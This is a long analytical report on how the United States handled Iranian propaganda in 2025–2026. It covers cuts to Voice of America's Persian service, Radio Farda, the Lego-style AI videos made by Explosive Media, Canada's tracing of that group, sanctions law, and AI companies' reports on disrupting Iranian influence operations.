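In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to dissolve its Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated foreign disinformation and election interference. She said this would free resources and end the risk of "further weaponization". The same month the Department of Homeland Security placed on leave staff who tracked disinformation and worked on election security. In March the Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies, including the whole Minerva Research Initiative, which paid academics to study what drives opinion and conflict in foreign societies.

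In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would fold the main functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had run, into other parts of her office. Analysts may therefore still have been following Iran's propaganda in 2026, but without a centre dedicated to coordinating the agencies' work.

### Voice of America's Persian service in 2025

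On 14 March 2025 Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which oversees VOA and several sister networks, to shrink to the minimum the law required. Most of the agency's staff would go on paid leave the next day, according to USAGM's *U.S. Agency for Global Media Complies with Presidential Executive Order* (2025). *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week* (Hong, 2026) reported that the agency sidelined 994 of its 1,147 federal employees and cut 594 of its 602 contractors.

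Those on leave included every employee of the Persian service. In a memo, the agency concluded that the law required it to keep two people for Persian. The State Department's inspector general later reprinted the memo in an evaluation of the cuts, which Bureaucracy Times' *The Agency Kept Two Persian Speakers Until a War Started* (2026) quotes at length. The inspector general found that USAGM hadn't used its own audience figures to decide which services to keep. Those figures put its weekly audience in Iran at 12.2 million adults, its fifth largest.

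Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and USAGM recalled its Persian-language staff by email the same day. One employee reached the office within three hours and worked until midnight on a one-hour broadcast, according to a report carried by the Free Speech Center. Kari Lake, whom Trump had put in charge of the agency, told Fox News that the staff were "simply being called back into the office" from paid leave.

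A week later the agency dismissed most of them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Lake said she had now eliminated 1,400 positions, 85% of the total. Two employees remained in the Persian service, and one couldn't broadcast because they didn't know Persian. Axios' *VOA's Iran mess* reported that VOA broadcast 75 minutes for Iran in the 72 hours around the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

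Axios put the earlier schedule at 24 hours a day, while RadioInfo Asia's *Voice of America abruptly reactivates Persian service amid Israel-Iran conflict* put it at four or more hours. Both could be right if the channel filled the rest of the day with repeats. Even if the normal schedule was only four hours a day, 75 minutes in three days was about a tenth of it.

| | Persian-service staff | Known airtime |
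|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2025 | Among VOA's largest divisions | At least 4 hours a day |
| 15 March 2025 | All on leave | None |
| 13–20 June 2025 | 50 to 75 people recalled | One hour on the first night |
| After 20 June 2025 | 2 | 75 minutes in 72 hours |
| 13 August 2025 | 27, including 21 in a central production unit | – |
| 6 July 2026 | 66 | – |

The last figure is higher than the roughly 40 federal employees Axios counted in the Persian division in June 2025. The division had also relied on contractors, so it may still have been smaller than before the cuts. But by the summer of 2026 the agency had rebuilt much of its Persian staff, while most of VOA's other language services remained off the air.

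### Output and court rulings during the 2026 war

The rebuilding came too late for the heaviest fighting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the Persian service as a skeleton crew two days before the war began. Congress had refused in January to eliminate the agency's budget and had approved $653 million, so money wasn't the main obstacle.

The service was on the air on 28 February. *Voice of America pushes Trump's message inside Iran as regime clamps down* (Compton and Baehr, 2026) reports that it covered the strikes and the death of Ali Khamenei, and carried Trump's remarks. Iran had cut internet connectivity to about 4% of normal, so most viewers would have needed a satellite dish. Dishes are illegal in Iran, but many people use them to watch foreign channels.

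Judge Royce Lamberth, a Reagan appointee, had been trying to restore VOA since 2025. That September he suspended about 500 layoffs and wrote that officials had been "running out the clock on the fiscal year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Voice of America Cuts Paused by US Judge in Blistering Order*. On 7 March 2026, a week into the war, he ruled that Lake had been running the agency unlawfully and voided her layoffs, CJR's *As US Bombs Iran, a Judge Rules on the Battle* (2026) reported. Ten days later he called the shutdown "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered 1,042 employees back to work, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

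They didn't return. On 31 March, three D.C. Circuit judges in *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026) suspended the return-to-work part of the order while the government appealed. In July the agency was still paying about 420 people a total of $1.6 million a week to stay at home. Over a year that would come to about $83 million, more than the GEC's former budget.

In September, Lamberth was still asking why the government refused to tell him what had happened to the agency. In October, government lawyers argued that parts of the case no longer mattered because USAGM had changed its policies, according to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* from Save VOA, a campaign site that supports the staff. VOA was then broadcasting in eight languages, down from 49 before the cuts.

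The content of the Persian service's broadcasts was as contentious as their quantity. Some of its journalists told NPR that it heavily promoted Trump and whatever the White House was saying about the war. They cited an hour-long programme praising Trump's first year back in office, according to Michigan Public's *Voice of America staffers sue, alleging Kari Lake put on propaganda* (2026). The head of the service, Ali Javanmardi, faced complaints that he had censored reporting on opposition figures such as Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, according to Jewish Insider's *Court ruling reviving VOA sparks cautious hope for expanded Iran coverage* (2026). Lake wrote that she had tried to "realign" the coverage with American foreign policy.

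If these accounts are accurate, more airtime wouldn't necessarily have helped. Before the shutdown, 86% of VOA's weekly audience worldwide considered its information at least somewhat trustworthy. Iranians already get a great deal of television that praises a leader, so similar broadcasts from the US government would give them little reason to risk owning a satellite dish.

### Radio Farda and the Kuwait transmitter

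The other American-funded Persian service, Radio Farda, belongs to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), a private non-profit network that receives federal grants. Farda reached 6.5 million people a week inside Iran, all through digital platforms, so it was very vulnerable to the regime's internet shutdown during the protests of January 2026.

Shortwave radio was the obvious fallback because it can reach listeners from abroad without an internet connection. USAGM had a powerful transmitter in Kuwait, but Lake blocked Farda from using it, according to Mediaite's *Kari Lake Blocks Radio Free Europe from Using U.S. Transmitter in Kuwait*, which drew on reporting by the media journalist Oliver Darcy. Darcy couldn't establish why. The network asked several times to use the transmitter, then rented airtime from commercial companies, as RFE/RL announced in *Radio Farda Returns to Shortwave,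 Bypassing Iran's Digital Blackout*.

USAGM resumed Farda's shortwave transmissions in early February, before the war, and its medium-wave transmissions in early March, within days of the war's start, a source at the network told Jewish Insider. The ban did most of its harm during the January protests, but its effects continued. USAGM still wanted the network to pay for the Kuwait broadcasts out of its grant, and the agency had earlier withheld so much money that Farda furloughed half its staff. In April, Senator Blumenthal's office was pressing the agency to use sites besides Kuwait and to stop passing the cost on to the network.

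Lake rejected the criticism and defended the cuts as part of a mandate to trim government, according to the Washington Examiner's *The battle between Kari Lake and her Iran broadcasting critics*. Her critics also accused USAGM of withholding money for nine months from the Open Technology Fund, which helps Iranians get around censorship. A USAGM official disputed that and said the agency had been working to deliver the funds as fast as possible.

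Farda still drew a large audience with half its staff. From 28 February to 17 March, it published 738 Instagram posts that received 105.5 million impressions, or almost 6 million a day. Iranian officials averaged about 18 million views a day on X early in the war, but they published far more posts. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, and because Iran was nearly offline, many of Farda's viewers must have been Iranians abroad. RFE/RL heard that university students inside the country were sharing shortwave radios.

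Iran's government evidently thought the service mattered. In August its armed forces threatened to add Farda and other Persian-language outlets to a list of potential military targets, according to Raufoglu's *As Iran Threatens Radio Farda And Other Media*. Others were trying to fill the gap. In *Media blackout in Iran*, Reporters Without Borders announced a new shortwave service that would broadcast to Iranians for two hours a day, using material from the independent site IranWire.

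### American messages to the Iranian people

Washington did address Iranians directly throughout the crisis. During the January protests, the State Department's Persian-language account on X posted footage of the demonstrations and accused Iran's leaders of living lavishly while people went without necessities, according to Iran International's *US State Department shares Iran protest video, voices support* (2026). On 24 February, the CIA published instructions in Persian for contacting it safely (Klepper, 2026). The instructions were meant for recruitment, which could succeed by reaching only a handful of well-placed people.

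When the bombing began, Trump told Iranians in a video that they should take control of their government once the United States had finished. The State Department shared the message on X, according to CiberCuba's *Message from Trump to the people of Iran* (2026). Rubio said on 2 March that he hoped Iranians could overthrow the regime. Iran International's *Rubio says 'people of Iran are incredible' but leadership is the problem* (2026) reported that he was still distinguishing the people from their rulers at the end of March.

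The most polished example, a Persian-language State Department video, came in June, during the ceasefire. Phillips (2026) reported on 4 June, in *Trump admin bypasses Tehran's isolation campaign to reach Iranians directly*, that it would run that day on two Persian-language outlets, BBC Persian and the London-based channel Iran International. The narrator praises Iran's history and its educated young people, then tells viewers that "a leadership that fears openness and chooses confrontation over opportunity is the problem". Fox News published the text in *State Department bypasses Tehran with direct message to Iranian people*, along with a statement from the department's spokesman, Tommy Piggott.

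Piggott's statement leaves little doubt that the department made the video, but it is less certain that anybody in Iran saw it. The department doesn't seem to have published the video or a transcript on its website, and neither channel appears to have confirmed showing it. Fox's wording could describe either a paid broadcast or a news item about the video.

The timing was sensible because Iran had just begun restoring internet access after 88 days, but it was also awkward because American negotiators were working on the June memorandum. Viewers who heard that they were "not the problem" could also remember Trump's threats in April, and even a well-staffed broadcaster could not have reconciled the two messages.

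### Testing the disarmament argument

The phrase "unilateral disarmament in the information war" comes from *As Iran War Rages, Trump's Gutting of Voice of America* by Kounalakis (2026), the publisher of the Washington Monthly. He was writing mainly about audiences inside Iran. He thought the United States should have been flooding the blacked-out country with credible news, encouraging defections from the Revolutionary Guards, and giving people some idea of a future after Khamenei. Instead, it depended on Persian-language broadcasts from the BBC, Iran International and Israel.

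Kounalakis's charge is largely fair for that purpose. The service was in no condition to cover a war after a shutdown, a recall, a mass dismissal and a partial rebuilding in less than a year. The inspector general's findings also support his criticism of the planning, because USAGM couldn't show that it had properly assessed the effect of losing experienced people. He gets one detail wrong when he credits Rubio with shutting the GEC and its 120 specialists. The centre had lost its funding under Biden, and Rubio closed only what was left.

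Kinzinger goes further and claims that the cuts explain why Iran was winning with Lego films. He writes that answering the films requires institutions that are culturally fluent and can distribute counter-messaging at scale, and that the US had such institutions and threw them away.

The record of the closed offices doesn't support this. The GEC was mainly a research office that needed permission to support campaigns abroad, and its Iran Disinformation Project had ended in embarrassment. VOA Persian broadcast to Iranians, whereas Explosive Media made its films in English for Westerners. Kinzinger also concedes that a factual rebuttal of a Lego animation almost always looks plodding and humourless, and these institutions produced mostly factual material.

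He could answer that the GEC's mandate covered all propaganda, including overt propaganda, and that it tracked Iranian messages aimed at Americans. With a few years of investment, its staff might have learned to be quick and funny. But more staff would not have helped much in 2026 while the administration was reportedly keeping embassies from writing their own posts about the war.

The argument is much stronger for the covert and false material that circulated alongside the satire. An FBI task force could have gone to court for the records of the Bluesky accounts that CSIS suspected, but couldn't prove, were tied to Iran. Trained analysts could also have spotted fabricated images and warned embassies before the images spread.

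Monitoring would have been useful even against the open jokes, because officials can't choose a response until they know what is spreading and where. The most useful public counts came from ISD, ASL19 and a unit of the Canadian government. No American agency seems to have published an equivalent. Intelligence analysts may have kept counts, but a classified estimate is little use to a press officer in Pretoria who has to decide quickly whether to reply to a post.

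The cancelled Pentagon research might have helped determine whether the satire changed anyone's mind. A researcher who had worked with Minerva told Defense One that countering Russia and China takes social science "to figure out what actually persuades people". Academic projects are too slow to guide a reply to a particular film, but a team already studying opinion in the Gulf or southern Africa could have surveyed people before and after the spring of 2026, which nobody appears to have done.

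The languages VOA had dropped probably mattered more to the contest over satire than its Persian service did. In late May it was producing content only in Dari, Pashto, Persian, Mandarin, Korean and Kurdish, according to Small Wars Journal's *New White House strategy would boost efforts to combat terrorist propaganda* (2026). Broadcasts in those languages would not reach most Indonesians, or most of the people following Iran's embassies in South Africa and Zimbabwe. Airtime for Afghanistan and Pakistan had fallen from 222 hours a week to 5. That month, the White House published a counterterrorism strategy calling for "effective counter-propaganda".

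VOA's main English website also published nothing new between March 2025 and 5 October 2026, when it began posting translations from the surviving services. Persian-speaking reporters with contacts inside Iran were best placed to document the arrests and killings that Brandt wanted Washington to publicise. But during the war many of VOA's reporters were on leave, and those still working had no active English-language VOA site where they could report these abuses to the audience of the Lego films.

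## Removing, tracing and sanctioning the video makers

Besides answering Iran's films, Washington could have tried to get them removed or to punish their makers. Technology companies removed some of the films in the spring of 2026, apparently on their own initiative. A Canadian government unit later published evidence linking Explosive Media to a senior Iranian official, but the US Treasury doesn't seem to have sanctioned the group.

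### YouTube's ban and the copies that followed

On 10 April Explosive Media complained on X that YouTube had taken down its channel "again" for "violent content", and asked whether Lego-style animations were really violent (Combs, 2026, *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*). A YouTube spokesman quoted in AFP's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026) said instead that the channel had violated YouTube's policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams, but he didn't elaborate. He dated the suspension to 27 March, two weeks before the group complained. The word "again" may explain the gap, since YouTube could have removed one channel in March and a replacement in April.

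The policy covers misleading thumbnails, comment spam, financial scams and unauthorised use of other people's content (The National, 2026). The group's appeal for Bitcoin and Solana donations on Telegram on 15 April can't have caused the removal, because the YouTube channel had already gone by then. YouTube may have objected to the imitation of Lego, or suspected the channel of hiding who ran it.

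YouTube wouldn't explain the ban, so Iran could offer its own explanation. *Iran Blasts YouTube Ban on Lego Mockery Videos* (Prager, 2026) reports that on 13 April Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry spokesman, accused the company of trying to "suppress the truth". Al Jazeera's *Iran slams YouTube ban on pro-Iranian group’s Lego-style AI videos* quotes his complaint that this had happened in "a land that proudly hosts Pixar". Iran was badly placed to defend free expression, since it had blocked X for years and was in the seventh week of a near-total internet blackout. But even viewers abroad who didn't trust Baghaei could find it suspicious that an American company had removed cartoons mocking the American president.

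The ban seems to have done little to limit the films' reach. AFP found other YouTube users still sharing them widely. Nobody appears to have published view counts from before and after the ban, but YouTube was never the group's main outlet, since TikTok supplied most of its audience in March. *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos* (Combs, 2026) reported on 6 May that the films were still appearing on almost every other platform.

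Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on 9 April, then restored it. The group used the block for publicity, telling its followers, "Look, we survived the ban." AFP also cited American reports that Instagram had taken an account down, though another in the group's name was active on 15 April. Meta, which owns Instagram, didn't comment. The group's accounts on X, TikTok and Telegram stayed up. Coverage of these removals doesn't show whether a platform also took down Legoism, a separate channel, after Microsoft traced it.

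The BBC reported that platforms were shutting down accounts that reposted the films and that new accounts appeared just as quickly. RRM Canada also found a growing number of imitators making similar videos. A platform can remove exact copies automatically, but it would have much more trouble with the imitators' new films.

All of these look like company decisions. *YouTube removes pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that YouTube told Middle East Eye it had acted "upon review", and none of the coverage mentions a request from the US government. Officials could have asked privately, but that seems doubtful. Max Lesser, the FDD analyst who had welcomed Rubio's cable, complained in May that the White House had largely avoided addressing the films. A leaked request would also have made the administration look hypocritical, because it had accused its predecessor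 of pressuring platforms.

Lego could have tried a copyright or trademark complaint, which wouldn't have required proving who paid for the films. The complaint might have failed, because the films copy a style and a court might have treated them as parody. The company stayed silent, although after Xinhua's 2020 film with Lego-like figures it had told reporters that it wasn't involved. Lesser guessed that the company now feared offending one side of a polarised debate. His colleague Max Meizlish suggested that it might be afraid of Iranian hackers.

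### How Canada traced the group

RRM Canada looked for Explosive Media's origins in its older Persian-language videos, which used human presenters. Its argument has four steps:

1. One man appears as a host in more than 20 of the Persian videos on the group's Telegram channel, starting with its earliest posts in June 2025. RRM Canada infers that he is probably involved in making the content.
2. An AI Lego-style video posted to Instagram on 17 March 2026 lists as a collaborator a man who strongly resembles the host. Instagram requires a collaborator to approve the credit, so nobody could have added his name without his agreement.
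3. The man credited on Instagram worked on Saeed Jalili's social media team during Jalili's unsuccessful run for president in 2024. He continued to appear on Jalili's official accounts afterwards. Jalili represents the supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body.
4. Jalili's Telegram account carried a post in which the same man told users to follow him at Explosive Media. RRM Canada thinks that Jalili or his associates probably agreed to this.

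The second step depends on a resemblance between two faces, and RRM Canada doesn't mention any technical comparison. The fourth step makes up for much of that weakness, because the man directed Jalili's followers to the group. The text puts his announcement in June 2025, but the posts cited in RRM Canada's endnotes date from December 2024 and January 2025, months before the group opened its Telegram and Instagram accounts. The BBC dates the group's first videos to early 2025, so it may have been using other accounts by then. The dating mistake makes the report look careless but doesn't undermine the connection.

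The four steps establish a personal tie between Explosive Media and a powerful politician's media team. They don't show that Jalili paid for the films, approved the scripts or knew about the switch to Lego. The report's opening claim to have "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state is therefore too strong. Its later wording, that the group is "likely linked" to Jalili, fits the evidence better.

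### A customer in Tehran

The best evidence about money came from the group. In April a representative who called himself Mr Explosive told the BBC's podcast *Top Comment* that he didn't work for the Iranian government. When questioned further, he admitted that the government was a "customer". He had already written to the BBC that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. He also said he was speaking over "journalist internet" that the government had granted him, at a time when most Iranians were offline.

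A studio can take government commissions and still keep some independence, such as choosing its own jokes. RTÉ's *Slopaganda* reports that the group's spokesman described its relationship with the state this way, but argues that Iran would have shut the group down if it lacked official support. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima as *How Iran Is Gaining Ground in the Information War*, similarly concluded that the group seemed to have the rulers' approval and some of their money. Together, the commissions, the internet access and the link to Jalili make a convincing case for state support, but it is less clear whether the state also directs the group.

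The group went back to claiming independence. In an interview that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN posted on 30 November, one member said that the government didn't run the group and that it earned money by selling and licensing its music, according to Gooya News (2026), a Persian-language site. He also claimed that a member of the US armed forces gave the group part of his monthly pay. He didn't name the donor, and the claim, if true, would be useful to Iranian propagandists.

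RRM Canada doesn't say why it published its findings, but its emphasis on Canadians suggests that the films' reach in Canada was one reason. It thinks a significant share of Canadian social media users probably saw the films between March and June, including many children under 16, whom the toy figures might attract. It also thinks the films were probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation of 2026. Monitoring such operations is the unit's job, so ignoring this one would have been harder to justify than reporting on it. Canada was also a more credible accuser than the United States, which was at war with Iran.

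No US agency seems to have published a comparable finding. American intelligence may well have known more than Canada did, but the State Department and FBI offices most likely to publish one had closed.

### Exposure when viewers already know the source

Few viewers of the Lego films can have mistaken which side the makers were on. When GB News shared one on TikTok in March, it captioned the clip as a propaganda video from Iranian state TV. The caption was probably wrong about who had made the film, but it was a blunter warning than RRM Canada later gave. The clip still drew a large audience.

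Iran wasn't embarrassed by the connection either. On 2 December Press TV, the English-language channel of Iran's state broadcaster, published *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026), which celebrated the group's appearance in an annual list of prominent Muslims.

Exposing who is behind the films is more useful when people treat them as news. One Explosive Media film showed Iran capturing an American airman whom US forces had actually rescued, and the group insisted that the rescue was a cover for stealing uranium. An American TikTok influencer then told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had broken the real story. Some of those viewers might have been more skeptical if they had known that Iranian officials were paying the studio. Correcting the claim about the airman would have been at least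 as important, because a studio's state funding doesn't prove that its claims are false.

Attribution can also influence people other than viewers. Journalists can stop describing the makers as independent activists, and donors can learn that the struggling studio asking for cryptocurrency has a government among its clients. Attribution also gives platforms a stronger reason to act than an unexplained breach of a spam policy. These effects would make the group's work harder, though viewers would still find the films just as funny.

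### How sanctions on influence operations work

Attribution also gives the Treasury evidence for sanctions. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations to whom Americans generally may not send money or provide services. American banks and companies must also freeze any property they hold for those on the list. The same restrictions apply to any company at least 50% owned by listed people. In many Iranian cases, foreign banks that deal with a listed person also risk American penalties, known as secondary sanctions.

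The Treasury has used this power against Iranian propagandists before. On 31 December 2024 it sanctioned the Cognitive Design Production Center, part of the Revolutionary Guards, along with a Moscow organisation tied to Russian military intelligence and that organisation's director (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*). The Iranian centre had been planning operations to inflame social and political tensions since at least 2023, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie, *United States sanctions two entities for attempting to interfere* (2025). The Federal Register notice lists the centre under both counterterrorism powers and an executive order on election interference.

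Explosive Media would be a slightly different case. Mocking a president about a war isn't obviously election interference, and Canada's evidence links Explosive Media to Jalili, not the Guards. A 2019 executive order may fit better because it allows sanctions on officials appointed by the supreme leader and on people who provide services to anyone already sanctioned under it. The Treasury would still need more evidence than a shared employee.

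There is no public sign that the Treasury has designated the group. It was focused on Iran's finances, which the economic campaign that Washington began on 24 August targeted sector by sector, according to Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026). Three months later the Treasury was still targeting Iran's hidden banking networks, according to OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026). If the aim was to put pressure on the government in Tehran, blocking oil money was a better use of investigators' time than pursuing the video makers.

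A designation would have caused the group some trouble, because American companies could cut off some of its income. The group collects cryptocurrency, says it sells music, and has accounts on Spotify and SoundCloud, though its members probably don't keep savings in American banks. Lesser wrote of the December 2024 sanctions, in a brief by FDD (2025), that punishing operators sends a strong message but "likely won't stem the tide". He preferred to penalize the people who order or fund the campaigns. Here that would mean whoever commissioned the films, and neither the group nor Canada has identified them.

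Sanctions also have little effect online if nobody enforces them. In June the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported that many sanctioned Iranians and organisations still had YouTube channels, including President Masoud Pezeshkian and the state broadcaster, which had been under US sanctions for more than a decade. The group argued that YouTube might have broken the law. Google said it was committed to complying with sanctions, and 63 of the channels disappeared within hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Youtube platforming members sanctioned by US for supporting IRGC, TTP says*. YouTube had banned Explosive Media, which doesn't appear to be under sanctions, more than two months before it removed these channels.

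### The waiver for Iran's state broadcaster

The government's own treatment of that broadcaster, Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting (IRIB), drew more criticism. On 1 September the conservative Washington Free Beacon revealed that Rubio had waived some sanctions on IRIB on 6 January and 2 July, telling Congress privately that the waivers were "vital to the national security of the United States". The article, *US Mysteriously Waives Sanctions Against Iran’s Bloodthirsty State Broadcaster, Again* (Kredo, 2026), pointed out that IRIB had aired nearly 100 forced confessions during the winter protests. On 23 August IRIB published a video offering $10 million for the killing of Trump's son Barron. Neither the White House nor the State Department would explain the waivers.

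The waiver is narrower than the headline suggests. A 2015 State Department notice describes an earlier version, which let companies sell IRIB satellite capacity and the ground connections that go with it. In return, Iran had promised not to jam satellites from its territory. A department spokesman said in February 2023 that successive administrations had renewed the waiver about 18 times since 2014, and that IRIB and its leaders otherwise remained under sanctions. Kredo describes the July version as covering payments for "ground connectivity" and telecommunications, which sounds much the same.

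The timing of the July waiver fits a routine renewal, though Kredo suggests it may have been a goodwill gesture to Tehran while the administration was seeking a ceasefire. A 2018 report in the Washington Free Beacon said that the waiver came up every 180 days, and Rubio's two signatures are 177 days apart. A former official told Kredo that it was "basically an autopilot waiver unless someone intervenes". On that schedule, the next renewal falls around the end of December.

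There may still be a case for renewing the waiver. Voice of America's Persian service reached most of its wartime viewers by satellite dish, so Washington had an interest in Iran not jamming satellites. But the 2018 report also cited evidence that Iran kept jamming broadcasts, and if that continued in 2026, the United States was getting little in return. Jason Brodsky of the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran wants the waiver rescinded because he considers the bounty videos incitement.

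The waiver is better evidence of inattention in Washington than of how the Lego films spread. They spread on TikTok and Instagram, which would have carried them whether or not IRIB could rent a satellite.

### American makers and the First Amendment

The government has far fewer options when the person making or sharing a video is in the United States. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so YouTube can drop a channel because it dislikes the content. Officials may criticise a video and ask a platform to reconsider it, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that they may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

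The First Amendment protects the American audience of foreign organisations operating abroad, though not the organisations themselves. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from overseas. Congress added a similar protection to sanctions law in 1988 by exempting films, publications and other informational materials from the president's emergency economic powers. Americans could therefore keep watching and sharing existing Lego films even if the Treasury sanctioned Explosive Media. The exemption would not cover paying the group to make a new film or donating part of a soldier's salary to it, and such a donation could already break the general restrictions on sending money to Iran.

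A case from July shows how awkward the distinction can be. According to a summary by the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026), the New York Post reported that one maker of Lego-style videos praising Iran lived in the United States. This person had about 180,000 followers, mostly on Instagram and TikTok, and had openly discussed the work on the Russian channel RT in April. The summary doesn't mention any payment or instructions from Iran. If there were none, the videos are a US resident's political opinions, which the Constitution protects even if they repeat the Iranian government's position.

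Working for Iran would change the legal position. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States under a foreign government's direction to register and label their material, but it doesn't ban the material. Helping the Revolutionary Guards is much riskier, because the United States has listed them as a terrorist organisation since 2019. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court allowed the government to punish even peaceful advocacy coordinated with such an organisation, though its ruling didn't extend to independent advocacy. Investigators would therefore need evidence of contact or payment, not just of an American's liking for Iranian talking points.

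Threats are another exception. One of the maker's videos celebrated Senator Lindsey Graham's death, which is legal, but another showed an attempt to kill Laura Loomer, a far-right commentator. To prosecute the Loomer video as a threat, the government would have to show that the maker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would take it as a threat of real violence. A court might accept that a Lego cartoon can be a threat, especially while Iranian state media were offering bounties, but prosecutors would have to base their case on the particular video and its context.

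They would also have to be sure who made it. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* attributed videos threatening Loomer to Explosive Media, which it called an outlet linked to the Guards. The two reports may describe different videos, or one that both makers posted. But if one report is wrong about the maker, the same cartoon could look like foreign propaganda in one and an American resident's speech in the other.

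## Threat reports from AI companies

RRM Canada could see only what Explosive Media had published, so it traced the group through a host's face and an Instagram credit. If the group made its films with an American company's AI model, that company may hold the prompts, discarded drafts and login records. Such records make Brandt's proposal attractive. She wants American AI companies to regularly publish what they learn about foreign influence work. OpenAI had already been doing this for two years when she wrote, and has exposed several covert Iranian campaigns. But no AI company seems to have said whether its models helped make the Lego films.

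### What an AI company can and can't see

An AI company can see people preparing a post, whereas a social platform sees the finished post, the account that published it and its audience. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes a group of users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for cartoons attacking American tariffs. They told it to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping, an instruction that X never saw. A second group asked for code to log in to several social networks automatically. It also had ChatGPT polish a report that recommended using believable everyday personas and backup accounts when running fake Facebook accounts.

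Reports that operators write for their bosses can reveal even more. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help discrediting Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, so OpenAI learned about those.

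A single account can also reveal a link between campaigns that look separate. In *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), OpenAI reported banning five accounts, one of which had been used to write for websites belonging to two Iranian networks that researchers had treated as unrelated. The operator had apparently rewritten ChatGPT's text before publishing it, possibly to avoid detection.

An AI company's own records don't show whether anyone watched what users made with its tools. OpenAI's investigators have to find the posts on X or Facebook and check the public counts, as any outsider would. The operators' own reports are unreliable because employees exaggerate. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that one Russian team had taken credit for events it had nothing to do with.

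AI companies and platforms therefore learn most when they share information with each other. In *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), OpenAI describes giving Meta information about an Instagram account, which Meta then confirmed was part of an Iranian operation. An article from CFR, the think tank where Brandt works, describes Meta acting in the same way against a Russian campaign. Companies can share information without publishing a report, but publishing one lets journalists and independent researchers join in.

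### Reporting before and after Brandt's essay

OpenAI announced its first removal of influence operations in May 2024, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024). By 2025 it was publishing reports about every four months, in February, June and October, and it published another on 25 February 2026.

In January 2025 Google also reported that Iranians accounted for three-quarters of the use of Gemini by influence operators it had identified. That spring Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to direct more than 100 fake accounts for several clients. Microsoft had named the Iranian network STORM-2035 after finding some of its websites in 2024. Brandt was thus asking for more systematic reporting from companies, several of which already reported on their own schedules and in their own formats.

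OpenAI published a threat report in February, three days before the war began, and its next one, in June, covered only Chinese operators. The company seems to have published nothing on Iran's wartime propaganda until 8 October. Its reports became more frequent after Brandt's essay, with one on a Russian campaign in August and the October report six weeks later.

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means activity that stays on one platform and that hardly anyone picks up. The table lists the Iranian cases it has rated since the start of 2025.

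| Published | Activity | Evidence of an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Articles and posts for two networks | 157 followers for one of the main X accounts | Low 2 |
| June 2025 | Batches of about a dozen posts in English or Spanish | 150–350 views for a typical post, and no likes | 1 |
| October 2026 | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
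| October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles under false names | One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |

The June 2025 figures come from OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), a study of operators who posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. By comparison, Iranian officials' posts averaged more than 22,000 views during the war. The companies documented some of Iran's least-watched propaganda, while embassies posted its most popular material under their own names.

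### The seven invented journalists

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI named the October case "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and opened social media accounts for several of them. They wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and used VPNs to hide their location. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the US-Iran conflict, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports.

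OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). That is one or two a week, which a single writer could have managed without AI. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR he thought ChatGPT's contribution was English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder to produce a few years ago (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

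The method was otherwise old. OpenAI compared the seven fake journalists to "Alice Donovan", a journalist whom Russian operatives invented in 2017, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* (2026). The newspaper found an article by one of the seven, "Noah Lamington", headlined "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent". The operators' social media comments were cruder. They cast the United States as the aggressor and Iran as its victim and suggested that Israel couldn't be trusted as an ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

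The rating of 4 is based on where the articles appeared and is weak evidence of how many people read them. A Facebook page's followers may never see a given article. Some of the placements required no editor's approval. One of the seven was active on Daily Kos, a progressive American site where anybody can post in the community section. Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a more serious example. According to NPR, NBC News found that the site published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, more than a fifth of the total.

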